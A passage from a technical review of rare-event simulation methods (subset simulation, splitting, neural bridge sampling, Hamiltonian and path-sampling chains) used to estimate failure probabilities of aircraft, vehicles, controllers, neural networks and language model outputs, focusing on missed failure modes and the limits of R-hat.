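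A population can also lose a tail by chance under a good score, with a different effect on the rate. With the original score and a population of 20, two members survive the first threshold, and both are on the same side about half the time. If both are in the upper tail, the typical final estimate is 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high because the first fraction, one tenth, includes landings on both sides, while the later fractions are calculated as if all of those landings were in the upper tail. If both survivors are in the lower tail, the estimate is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. Losing a mode therefore lowers the estimate to the remaining mode's probability only if the thresholds excluded the lost mode before its inputs were counted. If the population loses the mode afterwards, the estimate can be too high, too low or about right.

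### Breitung's counterexamples

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed a series of problems on which subset simulation goes wrong. Each has two inputs, so a plot shows where the samples went. He used 500 samples per threshold and a surviving fraction of one tenth.

The best-studied of them has two independent standard normal inputs. The system fails if the first exceeds 4, with probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or if the second exceeds 5, with probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Near the centre, the score improves ten times as fast with the second input as with the first. It improves more slowly with the second input once that input passes 2, and faster with the first once that input passes 3.5. The early survivors therefore mostly have a large second input, and the population moves towards failures caused by the second input, which are about a hundred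 times rarer.

In a 2022 paper, Kinnear and DiazDelaO repeated this example 100 times with Breitung's settings. In 77 runs the population never reached the main failure mode. The other 23 reached it but tended to overestimate the rate. The average of all 100 estimates was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, reasonably close to the reference value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, although hardly any single estimate was near that value. If the 77 runs each gave about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the other 23 must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, roughly three times the reference value.

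In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) ran the example 10,000 times with 500 samples per threshold and a surviving fraction of one fifth. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, within about 1% of the reference, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 2.9 times their mean. The typical error was 1.89 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of nearly 80. Reducing the relative error to 10% by averaging runs would take about 840 runs and 3.8 million evaluations of the system. Direct sampling needs about 3.1 million for the same precision, so subset simulation saves no evaluations on this problem at that setting. With 4,000 samples per threshold, the typical error was still a factor of five.

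Breitung also argues that the estimate should depend on which inputs fail, not on how the tester scores the others. In his example, a system fails if one input exceeds 5 or another falls below −4. With a linear score, subset simulation gave about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct. He then replaced the second input's score with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same point, and reports an estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The formula printed in the paper can't produce that result. Near the centre, the S-shaped curve is always the smaller of the two scores, so it determines the ranking. It ranks the samples in the same order as the linear score did, so they should still move toward −4. His general point still holds, because the two scores for the landing aircraft describe the same failures and usually lead to different estimates.

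Breitung also tried a problem with four equally likely failure modes, one in each quadrant of the plane. In 50 runs, subset simulation found one mode once, two modes 11 times, three modes 29 times and all four nine times. He suggested that this could lead to systematic underestimation. But when Kanjilal and Bect ran a problem of the same form 10,000 times, the average estimate with 500 samples per threshold was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the reference value of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The modes are mirror images, so the later fractions are the same in all four, and a population that has lost three of them by chance still gives roughly the right total. However, it gives no information about the three lost modes, which an engineer would need to repair them.

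Breitung also objects to the reported error. Its derivation assumes that each fraction is unbiased and that the fractions' errors are small enough for a linear approximation. A confidence interval based on it also assumes that the estimates are roughly normally distributed. In 500 runs of a standard textbook example, the estimates were strongly skewed, but their logarithms were close to normal. An interval computed on the logarithmic scale is therefore more sensible, though it still can't account for a mode the run never found.

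Breitung accepts that enough samples will solve any one of his examples, but he objects that a user who has only the output of subset simulation can't see that the result is wrong, and so doesn't know when to add samples. He recommends using the method only when the user can verify the result some other way. *Subset sampling method*, a help page for the open-source statistics library OpenTURNS, now reflects the counterexamples and warns that certain shapes of the failure boundary can stop the method from converging to the true failure probability.

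### Algorithms that try to keep every mode

Other researchers have responded to Breitung mainly with new algorithms. Kanjilal and Bect divide the input space into bins, each covering a range of directions from the centre and having its own threshold. Samples from a region where the score improves slowly are then compared only with others in the same bin. With 500 samples, the typical error dropped from a factor of nearly 80 to a factor of about three when the two modes of the first counterexample fell in different bins, but there was no improvement when the main mode shared a bin with half of the smaller one. The user therefore needs some idea of where the failures are before choosing the bins. Using one bin for every combination of input signs would avoid that choice, but 100 inputs would need 2¹⁰⁰ bins.

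On the four-mode problem, Kanjilal and Bect's method kept all the modes but estimated the total slightly less accurately than ordinary subset simulation, because it had to set four thresholds with the same number of samples. They consider the loss of accuracy acceptable when the tester needs to know how much each mode contributes.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO's 2022 algorithm looks for the divisions automatically. It takes pairs of samples and evaluates the system halfway between them. If the midpoint is further from failure than both samples, the two probably belong to different groups. The algorithm then splits the input space between the groups and continues separately in each part. In the crosswind example, the midpoint of 4.1 and −4.3 is −0.1, an almost calm landing, so the test correctly separates the tails. The test needs one extra simulation per pair, however many inputs the system has.

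Their 2026 method uses the same midpoint test to search for failures one chain at a time. Once a chain has ended in a region, later chains reject any input that the test assigns to that region, so they search elsewhere. The failures found this way become starting points for Metropolis chains, and the method fits an importance sampling proposal to those chains' draws. The importance weights then give the normalising constant, so the rate doesn't depend on a population surviving a series of thresholds. Kinnear and DiazDelaO report that, on several test problems, the method consistently avoided the two-peaked estimates of older methods. It can still only cover regions that some chain has reached.

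*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) tests adaptive importance samplers on a system with four failure regions and a failure probability of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. An existing sampler found only the two regions that contain the most probable failure points, while the paper's new method found all four. The new method also settled on the most probable points when it had fewer than four proposal distributions, so the user has to choose at least as many proposals as there are failure regions.

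### Why R-hat does not suit a splitting population

In subset simulation, the chains may be only ten steps long, and they start from samples that passed the previous threshold rather than from overdispersed points. A ten-step chain covers little of its target distribution, so R-hat can be well above 1.01 even when the samples from all the chains together represent that distribution correctly.

Longer chains would make R-hat more misleading in the crosswind example. After the fourth threshold, a correct population has 70% of its chains in the upper tail and 30% in the lower. If each chain ran for thousands of steps without crossing between tails, R-hat for the crosswind would be about 17. In a population that had lost the lower tail, all the chains would agree and R-hat would approach 1, so the check would reject the correct population and pass the wrong one. This happens because R-hat tests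 whether each chain covers the whole target by itself, which splitting doesn't require.

The chains also share ancestors. After the first threshold, at most 100 of the original 1,000 landings have descendants, and that number can only fall. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) describes this as a general property of methods that repeatedly copy and discard samples. Two chains may agree because they descend from the same landing.

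*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) gives an extreme case. The rare event is a journey from one region to another through either of two channels. In one run, all 20 members of the final population descended from two ancestors. In most of the runs that completed the journey, every successful member used the same channel. About half the runs used each channel with one score, but very few used the upper channel with another. Those few gave much larger estimates and contributed a large part of the average. The paper proves that the method is unbiased with either score, so the average over infinitely many runs is the same. However, a tester who made only a few runs with the second score would probably get too low an estimate.

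One can estimate the error from the family tree of a single run. *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (Du, 2019) proves that such an estimate approaches the correct variance as the population grows, even when the algorithm adapts its settings during the run. This approach accounts for shared ancestry better than treating the chains as independent. But if no ancestor came from the lower tail, the family tree contains no information about that tail.

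It is better to compare independent repeats of the whole procedure, each with new initial draws. The tester can check whether the estimates, on a logarithmic scale, differ by more than their reported errors. It also helps to record which kinds of failure each run ended with, since runs can agree on the rate while finding different kinds.

How well repeating the run works depends on how often a run finds the missing mode. In Breitung's first counterexample, where 77% of runs missed the main mode, ten repeats would all miss it about 7% of the time. In the crosswind example with the misleading score, ten runs of 1,000 initial landings each would all miss the lower tail about 75% of the time and give similar rates, near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. A 95% chance of at least one suitable initial landing would take about 100,000 landings in total, whether in one large population or many small ones.

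The tester can also change the score. Rerunning the landing example with the original score would reveal the lower tail at once, because the two scores rank landings differently in how promising they are. Where the thresholds are mild enough, direct sampling can independently check the early fractions. In the crosswind example, it would confirm that one landing in a hundred passes the second threshold. But that fraction is correct even in the run that later misses the lower tail, so agreement at mild thresholds can't replace a search for other kinds of failure.

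### Splitting on neural networks

Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting to measure how often small changes to a neural network's input cause an error. They first tested it on a small network that decides whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already checked 500 properties of this network by formal verification, which proves whether a property can be violated. They found that 172 of the properties could be violated and the other 328 could not.

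The splitting runs used a population of 10,000, kept one tenth of it at each threshold, and then took 1,000 Metropolis steps for every member. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one and returned zero for the other 328. Direct sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. The two methods gave matching estimates where violations were common enough for direct sampling to measure.

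If a property has no violations, no threshold reaches 0 and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues stop the algorithm and report zero when the running product falls below a chosen minimum. In a later experiment, that minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A reported zero means the search found no failure before its estimate fell below the minimum. It doesn't prove that the true rate is below the minimum, because the population may have moved away from the failures.

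The image experiments measured the probability that random changes to the pixels, each within a limit ε, would change a classifier's chosen class. The score was the largest amount by which any wrong class exceeded the original one. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), Webb and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and tested ten images at several values of ε. They compared the results with five billion direct draws wherever failures were frequent enough. For CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), they used a much larger network, with about two million parameters. Memory limited the sample population to 300, and the direct check used five million draws.

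Webb and colleagues ran each estimate 30 times, and the error bars of three standard errors were barely visible on their plots. The estimates stabilized as the number of Metropolis steps grew. On MNIST, about 250 steps per threshold gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many inputs, needed longer chains, as did rarer failures. On the collision network, letting more than a tenth of the samples survive each threshold introduced a bias, which Webb and colleagues attribute to chains that mix imperfectly and depend on where they start.

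The evidence is strongest for failures that direct sampling could also count. For rarer failures, the evidence is agreement between repeats and between longer and shorter chains. An image can be misclassified as any of several classes, and each could be a separate failure mode. If the score favours one class early on, all 30 runs may end up in that class and agree closely. Counting the wrong classes in each final population would be an easy way to check for this.

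### Neural bridge sampling

Thresholds have a practical drawback, which is that a chain simply rejects any candidate on the wrong side and gets no guidance about which way to move. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace them with tilted distributions, which make inputs gradually less likely the further they are from failure. Let d(x) be the distance from failure, equal to 0 when the system fails. The k-th unscaled density is

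ρ_k(x) = p(x) exp(−β_k d(x))

β₀ is 0, which gives the input distribution, and the algorithm raises β step by step. The density now changes smoothly with d(x), so the chains can use the slope of d(x) to choose moves towards failure. Sinha and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current input as a rolling ball and the slope as the force on it.

They also estimate the ratio of constants, Z_k/Z_{k−1}, using draws from both neighbouring distributions. Between each pair they place a bridge density, √(ρ_{k−1}ρ_k), with total mass Z_B. The average of √(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}) over draws from distribution k − 1 equals Z_B/Z_{k−1}, and the average of √(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k) over draws from distribution k equals Z_B/Z_k. Dividing the first average by the second cancels the unknown Z_B and gives Z_k/Z_{k−1}. The final estimate is the product of these ratios, multiplied by the fraction of draws from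 the last distribution that fail. Path sampling extends the idea to a continuous series of distributions, and the multistate Bennett estimator uses draws from all the distributions at once.

The ratios are accurate when neighbouring distributions overlap. Sinha and colleagues measure the overlap by G, the integral of the square root of the product of the two scaled densities, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. With K steps and N samples, the squared relative error of the failure rate is at most about 2KD/N if 1/G² is at most D for every neighbouring pair. To increase the overlap, they train a normalising flow after each step. This is a neural network that reversibly maps the samples onto something close to a standard normal distribution. Training it needs few extra simulations, and the mapping also makes the target distribution easier for the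 chains to explore.

The bound assumes a large population and chains that have mixed well. Sinha and colleagues note that the tester can estimate every term in their error formula from a single run. But if neighbouring populations have lost the same mode, their overlap can look excellent, and the estimated error will be small for the same reason as in splitting.

They compared four methods with equal numbers of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 for each system. The table gives the typical error over ten trials, computed from the squared errors they report, as a percentage of the true failure rate.

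| System | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Splitting | Bridge without flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-input problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent, AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
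| Racing agent, WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified a neural network controller for this problem over a range of starting positions with the car at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller sometimes failed. The failing region is narrow and sharply curved, so the chains mixed poorly. Splitting did worse here than direct sampling, which doesn't use chains.

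The rocket problem has 100 inputs that describe wind gusts during a landing. Sinha and colleagues set a limit of one failure in 100,000 landings. Rocket 1 fails more often than that, and only neural bridge sampling established this with confidence. For both rockets and the mountain car, they computed the true rates from 50 million direct simulations, so the errors in those rows include any bias from a missed failure mode.

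The racing results are weaker evidence. Each simulation took up to a minute, and the reference rates come from two million direct simulations, which would contain about 50 failures of one agent and 19 of the other. Because these rates are uncertain, Sinha and colleagues report only how much the ten estimates varied. That variation would be small even if every trial missed the same mode. The first agent, AttentionAgentRacer, has two kinds of failure, so this could have happened. Checking would require comparing how often each kind appears in the ten trials and in the direct simulations.

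## Chains that search for failures of controllers and vehicles

Neural bridge sampling moves a population from ordinary inputs to failures in stages. Other methods run chains directly among the failures of a simulated controller or vehicle, so researchers must first choose where each chain starts. That choice affects which failures the chains find and whether R-hat can reveal that some are missing.

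### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on disturbance sequences

In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) sampled failures of three simulated systems. Each input x is the full sequence of disturbances in one run, such as a random push every tenth of a second. Because a random walk moves poorly among so many numbers, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the rolling-ball method also used in neural bridge sampling.

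Let U(x) be minus the logarithm of the unscaled target density, so that likely inputs have a low U. The ball rolls over a surface of height U, and one step of the chain works as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum r, with one standard normal number for each number in x.
2. Follow the ball for L short moves of size η. Each move changes r to r − (η/2)∇U(x), then x to x + ηr, then r to r − (η/2)∇U(x) again, where ∇U is the slope.
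3. Accept the end point x′ with probability min(1, exp(H(x, r) − H(x′, r′))), where H(x, r) = U(x) + r·r/2. Otherwise stay at x.

The unknown μ cancels, as in the Metropolis algorithm. The short moves keep H, the ball's total energy, nearly constant, so the chain accepts most end points, even distant ones. Delecki and colleagues used the No-U-Turn version, which chooses L by stopping when the path starts to double back. They computed the slope with software that differentiates the whole simulation, including the controller, so the method works only on simulators that such software can differentiate.

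Following the slope helps much less when the chain has to cross between separate modes. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk*, note that for many common targets the running time of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo grows as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, while that of a random walk grows in direct proportion. But they found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is often no faster when the target has several well-separated modes. In one class of such targets, the two methods have identical spectral gaps, a measure of how quickly a chain stops depending on its starting point.

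### Smoothing the edge of the failure region

The failure distribution drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the failing region, so a safe input has no slope to follow. Delecki and colleagues therefore replaced the hard edge with a normal density in the distance to failure, Δ(x), which is 0 for every failing input:

log target = log p(x) + log N(Δ(x); 0, ε) + constant

The variance ε controls the smoothing, and values from 0.01 to 0.1 worked well on the problems tested. The added term is constant among failures, so if a chain has sampled the smoothed target correctly, the tester can discard the safe draws and the rest will follow the failure distribution.

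Even a perfect sampler of the smoothed target can produce many safe draws. In the crosswind example, with Δ as the distance to the nearer limit, only 57% of its draws would be failures at ε = 0.01 and only 14% at ε = 0.1. A smaller ε produces a smaller share of safe draws but makes the edge steeper, so the ball needs shorter moves. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of Hamiltonian methods, lists such geometric difficulties as something to check separately from mixing and efficiency.

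Smoothing doesn't connect the two tails either. At ε = 0.1, the smoothed density midway between them is about 10⁻³³ of its value at 4. To roll across, a ball at 4 would need a momentum above 12, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ at each step. A Metropolis chain is far more likely to make the single jump of 8.2 units that would take it across.

### A pendulum, a car and a lunar lander

Delecki and colleagues expected some chains to stay in one mode, so they ran many chains from different starting points and used more of them on the harder problems.

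In the first problem, a small neural network keeps a pendulum upright while random torques push it. The network fails if the pendulum tilts 0.5 radians (29 degrees) to either side within five seconds. In the second, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The disturbances are errors in the car's sensors and changes in the pedestrian's speed and direction, and a failure is a collision. In the third, a lunar lander has noisy readings of altitude, horizontal speed and rotation, and it fails if it lands faster than 6 metres per second. Every chain had 1,000 draws.

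| System | Chains | Share of draws that fail | Same, direct sampling | Coverage score | Same, direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.75 | 0.024 |
| Car and pedestrian | 20 | 0.78 | 0.0005 | 0.020 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Lunar lander | 30 | 0.16 | 0.00003 | 0.21 | 0.000015 |

The chains produced between two and nine times as many failures per second as direct sampling, even counting the time spent computing slopes. In the car problem, direct sampling and an older MCMC method found only collisions caused by sensor errors, while the chains also found cases where the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. In the lander's most likely failure, the altitude reading is slightly too low at first and then too high at the critical moment, so the lander doesn't increase its thrust in time.

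The coverage score comes from a grid of n points, spaced g apart, over the space of disturbances:

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(dⱼ, g)/g

Here dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest sampled failure. A grid point adds to the score only if a sampled failure lies within g of it. The grid may include regions where the system never fails, so even a perfect sampler may score below 1, and scores for different systems aren't comparable. The score also ignores how many failures are in each region. In the crosswind example, a sample with 999 failures in the upper tail and one in the lower could score almost as high as a sample with the correct 700 and 300.

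### What R-hat would have detected

Delecki and colleagues do not report R-hat. If chains stay in different modes, as the design allows, R-hat should be high for any quantity that differs between the modes. For the pendulum, the angle at the moment of failure would be close to 0.5 in some chains and −0.5 in others, with almost no variation within a chain, so its R-hat would be very large. This would mean that no chain had moved between the two directions often enough to estimate the share of failures in each, even though the chains together had found both.

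The choice of quantity would matter here too. The log-likelihood of the disturbances averaged −28.1 for failures in the positive direction and −17.4 in the negative, with a standard deviation of 9.59 over all failures. If seven chains had stayed in the positive direction and three in the negative, R-hat for the log-likelihood would be about 1.18, which would pass the old threshold of 1.2.

The chains' failures averaged −24.66 overall, which, given the average for each direction, implies that about 68% of them were in the positive direction. Failures found by direct sampling are independent draws from the true failure distribution, and they averaged −18.44. If the chains' averages for each direction are right, only about 10% of failures should be in the positive direction. The 10% is rough, because 10,000 direct draws at a failure rate of 0.003 contain only about 30 failures, but the sampling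 error of about five percentage points is too small to explain the difference from 68%. The chains were good at finding both kinds of failure but greatly overstated the share in the positive direction.

For the lander, the failing share of 0.16 could mean that each of the 30 chains failed about one time in six, or that five chains always failed and 25 never did. Because the smoothed target includes safe inputs, the failure indicator can vary within a chain, so its R-hat could help distinguish the two cases. In the second case, R-hat would be infinite, or NA in current software.

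As in the crosswind example, pooling such chains gives each mode a share equal to the fraction of chains that started in it, regardless of the mode's true probability or how long the chains run.

Choosing starting points by optimisation can further distort each failure mode's share of the draws. For each lander chain, Delecki and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, in which five candidate points move for 100 rounds towards the best points found so far. How often the search ends in a given mode depends on how easily it can reach that mode. In the crosswind example, an optimiser that starts from a random landing and moves to the nearer limit would end in the upper tail 54% of the time. Of 30 chains, about 16 would then start in the upper tail and 14 in the lower, so the pooled draws would put 47% of failures in the lower tail instead of 30%. With chains restricted to failures, R-hat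 for the crosswind would be about 21.

The tester has to estimate each mode's probability separately to correct the shares. Importance weights can do this if the proposal covers every mode. In a 2024 paper on state-dependent proposals, Delecki and colleagues use MCMC draws to train such a proposal, then estimate the failure probability by importance sampling.

### Starting at the most likely failure

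Lipkis and Agogino of NASA start all their chains at a single failure. They find it with adaptive stress testing, a method that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed for aircraft and self-driving cars (*Adaptive Stress Testing*). A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, chooses the disturbances in a simulation. The program gets more reward for choosing likely disturbances and for moving the system closer to failure, plus a bonus when the system fails. The sequence of disturbances with the highest total reward is approximately the most likely failure.

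Lipkis and Agogino argue that starting a chain at the most likely failure avoids the slow approach from an unusual one. The chain still needs a short burn-in, because the most likely failure isn't typical either. In their first test, a drone fails if five random changes in altitude add up to a fall of 15 metres. The most likely failure has five equal drops of 3 metres, while nearly all random failures have uneven ones.

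### The path-sampling identity

To get a failure rate from the chains, Lipkis and Agogino use path sampling. The tilted distributions are the same as in neural bridge sampling, with d(x) for the distance from failure, but the strength of the tilt, b, now increases continuously from 0. The total mass at strength b is

z(b) = ∫ p(x) exp(−b d(x)) dx

At b = 0 this is 1. As b grows without limit, only inputs with d(x) = 0 keep any weight, so z(b) approaches μ. Differentiating the logarithm gives

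d ln z / db = (1/z(b)) ∫ −d(x) p(x) exp(−b d(x)) dx = −E_b[d(x)]

where E_b is the average over the tilted distribution of strength b. Integrating over all strengths gives

ln μ = −∫ E_b[d(x)] db, from b = 0 to ∞

The log failure probability is therefore minus the area under the curve of average distance against tilt. For the drone, the average distance is about 14 metres with no tilt and below 1 metre at a tilt of b = 4, and the area is 25.3. A chain can estimate each average without knowing μ. Gelman and Meng (1998), in *Simulating Normalizing Constants*, prove more generally that the derivative of ln z equals the average derivative of the log density for any smooth series of distributions. Physicists had long used the same idea to calculate energy differences.

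Because b has no upper limit, Lipkis and Agogino set b = −β/ln θ, with θ between 0 and 1 and β a fixed scale. The identity becomes

ln μ = −E[ β d(x) / (θ (ln θ)²) ]

where θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x comes from the tilted distribution for that θ. They draw many values of θ, run a chain for each and average the results. The spread of these results gives the standard error.

### The drone test and its bias

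The drone problem has a known answer. The total of five independent standard normal changes has a standard deviation of √5 metres, so the failure probability is 1 − Φ(15/√5) = 9.85 × 10⁻¹², where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its natural logarithm is −25.343. With 10,000 values of θ and 1,000 steps per chain, Lipkis and Agogino estimated this logarithm as −25.480, with a standard error of 0.575.

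The estimated probability is about 13% too low, well within its error. A 95% interval would run from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹¹ runs to reach the same relative error, roughly 30,000 times as many as the ten million used here.

Lipkis and Agogino then repeated the estimate with 1,000 random seeds. If the estimates were unbiased and their standard errors correct, the errors divided by the standard errors would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation was 1.023, but the mean was 0.695, so the estimated failure probability tended to be too high. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 89% of the time. They suggest that the mean approaches ln 2, or 0.693, but they have no derivation and have not determined the cause.

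Two features of the procedure would bias the estimate in this direction. First, each chain starts at a failure, where the distance is 0, and the average includes every draw from the first step on, which makes the average distance too small and ln μ too high. With steps of this size in five dimensions, the effect of the start lasts for roughly ten steps, or 1% of the chain, and would raise ln μ by about 0.25.

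The other is the factor 1/(θ (ln θ)²), which grows very large near θ = 0. Ten thousand uniform draws seldom include many values below 1/10,000, and omitting that range raises ln μ by about another 0.1. The observed bias was about 0.4, so the two effects could explain most of it. The tester could reduce both by discarding the first steps of each chain and drawing small values of θ more often. Gelman and Meng allow any distribution for θ, as long as the tester divides each result by the density at the θ drawn.

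The square of the same factor has no finite average, so the estimator's true variance is infinite, which is a problem for the standard error. This hardly matters with 10,000 values of θ, because values near 1 contribute almost all of the observed variation.

### Why shared starts defeat R-hat

R-hat doesn't apply to the procedure as Lipkis and Agogino run it, because each value of θ has a different target and only one chain. A tester could run several chains for each θ. But R-hat relies on overdispersed starting points, and the chains wouldn't have them if they all began at the same failure. R-hat could then stay near 1 while every chain explored the same part of the target distribution.

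Random starts have a related weakness. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that when a sampler draws every candidate from one fixed distribution, diagnostics such as R-hat have an appreciable chance of passing an inaccurate run.

A missed mode doesn't always spoil a path-sampling estimate. Suppose all chains in the crosswind example start at 4. At mild tilts they still pass through calm weather and visit both sides. At strong tilts they stay on the upper side. If the change happens at strength b₀, the estimate in a long run is

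estimated μ = (probability of the upper tail) / (upper side's share of z(b₀))

At b₀ = 3.5 the upper side's share is 65%, so the estimate is 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, only 8% too high. The chains crossed between the sides for long enough to account for most of the lower tail's contribution, even though the strongly tilted chains never visit that tail.

With the misleading score from the landing example, chains that start at 4 almost never reach the lower tail at any tilt. The estimate then covers only the upper tail, but R-hat would be near 1 at every tilt. Starting a few chains below −4.2 would reveal the problem, because at strong tilts they would stay there and differ from the others.

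The drone test can't show this kind of error because the drone has only one way to fail, by falling. Lipkis and Agogino's second system, a multirotor aircraft, has four ways to fail. The aircraft has to hover at the centre of a square while random disturbances move it, and it fails if it leaves the square. A sign error in the controller creates four diagonal corridors, one towards each corner, where the controller makes no correction. Reinforcement learning found the corridors after about 10,000 trials, and the MCMC stage used ten million. Ten million direct sampling runs found no failures, which puts the failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence.

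Lipkis and Agogino show sampled flight paths for this system but report no failure probability to compare with a known answer, so the accuracy of their estimator on a system with several failure modes is untested. Symmetry allows a partial check. The square, the disturbances and the faulty rule are the same in all four directions, so each corridor should contain a quarter of the failures from a central start. Lipkis and Agogino mention that some asymmetries from the learned starting policy are still visible among the samples and gradually fade.

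If a tester ran several chains on this system from different corridors, the distance from the centre would be a poor quantity to monitor because it is the same in all four corridors. The horizontal coordinates at the moment of failure, monitored separately, would distinguish every pair of corridors.

### Chains that also repair the system

In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) use chains to find failures and improve the system at the same time. Their examples include drone swarms in uncertain winds, power grids with damaged lines and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. Each input has a cost J(x), which is higher when the system performs worse, and the target is proportional to p(x) exp(J(x)). This tilted distribution favours high-cost inputs, but it can include inputs that cause no failure. Dawson and Fan don't estimate its normalising constant or a failure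 rate.

Five or ten failure chains start at random draws from the input distribution. In each round, one set of chains searches for designs that perform well against the current failures, and the failure chains then search for inputs that make the best design fail. A run has 10 to 100 rounds of five or ten steps each. The failure chains' target changes with the design every round, so R-hat over a whole run would mix draws from different targets. Within one round, the chains are too short for R-hat to be useful. Some runs end with plain gradient descent, which improves the solutions but no longer samples from the target.

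Dawson and Fan report no R-hat or effective sample size. Their evidence of convergence includes plots of the best design's cost over the rounds, for four random seeds and a fixed set of 100 random test cases. Chains that use the slope generally improved the design faster than random-walk chains. These curves measure how well the repair works, and they can level off while every chain is missing the same kind of failure.

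Dawson and Fan also compare the predicted failures with 100,000 random test cases. In the drone and power-grid problems, two competing methods wrongly indicated that they had repaired every failure they predicted, while the random cases still had a long tail of high costs. Dawson and Fan's predictions matched the worst of that tail. The test cases are independent draws, so the comparison can reveal a missing mode, but a mode with a probability below about 3 in 100,000 could easily be absent from the test cases too.

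The third kind of evidence is a theorem that bounds the number of steps the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm needs by roughly the square of the number of dimensions. This algorithm takes one noisy step along the slope and then accepts or rejects it. The theorem requires the log input density to curve downwards by at least m outside a ball of radius R, the slope of the cost to change at a rate of at most L, and m to be greater than L.

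For a normal input distribution with the same variance in every direction, the log density has the same downward curvature everywhere. If that curvature exceeds L, log p(x) + J(x) also curves downwards everywhere, so the target has only one peak. For these input distributions, the theorem therefore applies only when there are no separate modes. Other input distributions can have several peaks inside the ball, but the full bound in the appendix includes a factor of e^(40LR²), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when LR² = 1.

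*MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026) uses the same Langevin algorithm to run four chains on a target with two equal peaks. After 20,000 steps each, the chains pass the standard R-hat and effective sample size checks, but all four have missed the left peak.

Dawson and Fan include tempering, which changes the target gradually from the input distribution to the tilted one, to help chains reach separate modes. They found that none of their problems needed it for convergence. A follow-up, *RADIUM* (2024), gives tempering a larger role because ordinary MCMC is poor at exploring failures with many separate modes.

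### Checking against independent failures

Recent work on controllers and vehicles does not seem to use R-hat or effective sample size as a standard check. Dorman and colleagues accept chains only when R-hat is below 1.1, but they test language models. Several driving and control studies instead compare a sampler's output with failures from direct simulation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures how many generated runs end in a collision, how well they match the common kinds of true failure, and how much of the variety of true failures they include. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) also compares its samples with failures from long direct simulations.

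This comparison takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million simulations of a car at an intersection, run over three weeks. They produced between 1,017 and 1,892 failures in each of four scenarios, about 5,000 in total, or six per million runs.

Independent failures can reveal a mode that every chain has missed. A set of 1,000 such failures has a 95% chance of including any given mode that holds at least 0.3% of the failure distribution, even if the mode's location is unknown. At the drone's failure rate of 10⁻¹¹, however, collecting 1,000 independent failures would take about 10¹⁴ simulations. A tester could make the drone's disturbances larger until direct sampling becomes practical and check the chains at that level, but different failures may dominate at the original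 level.

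## Chains that search for rare language model outputs

Studies of controllers and vehicles seldom report R-hat, but Dorman and colleagues use it to decide which samples of language model text to keep. They asked how often TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories, writes something very hard to read. For such a model, a passage at university level counts as unwanted behaviour. They also asked how often it writes text that it gives an unusually high or low probability.

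They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, a standard formula:

score = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A text that scores 1 suits a child of five or six, and one that scores 14 suits a university student. Every text began with the same opening of a children's story, which breaks off mid-word at "there lived a rhinoc", and the model added 100 tokens.

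### Rewriting the end of a story

The chains sample tilted distributions, here based on the score φ(x):

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

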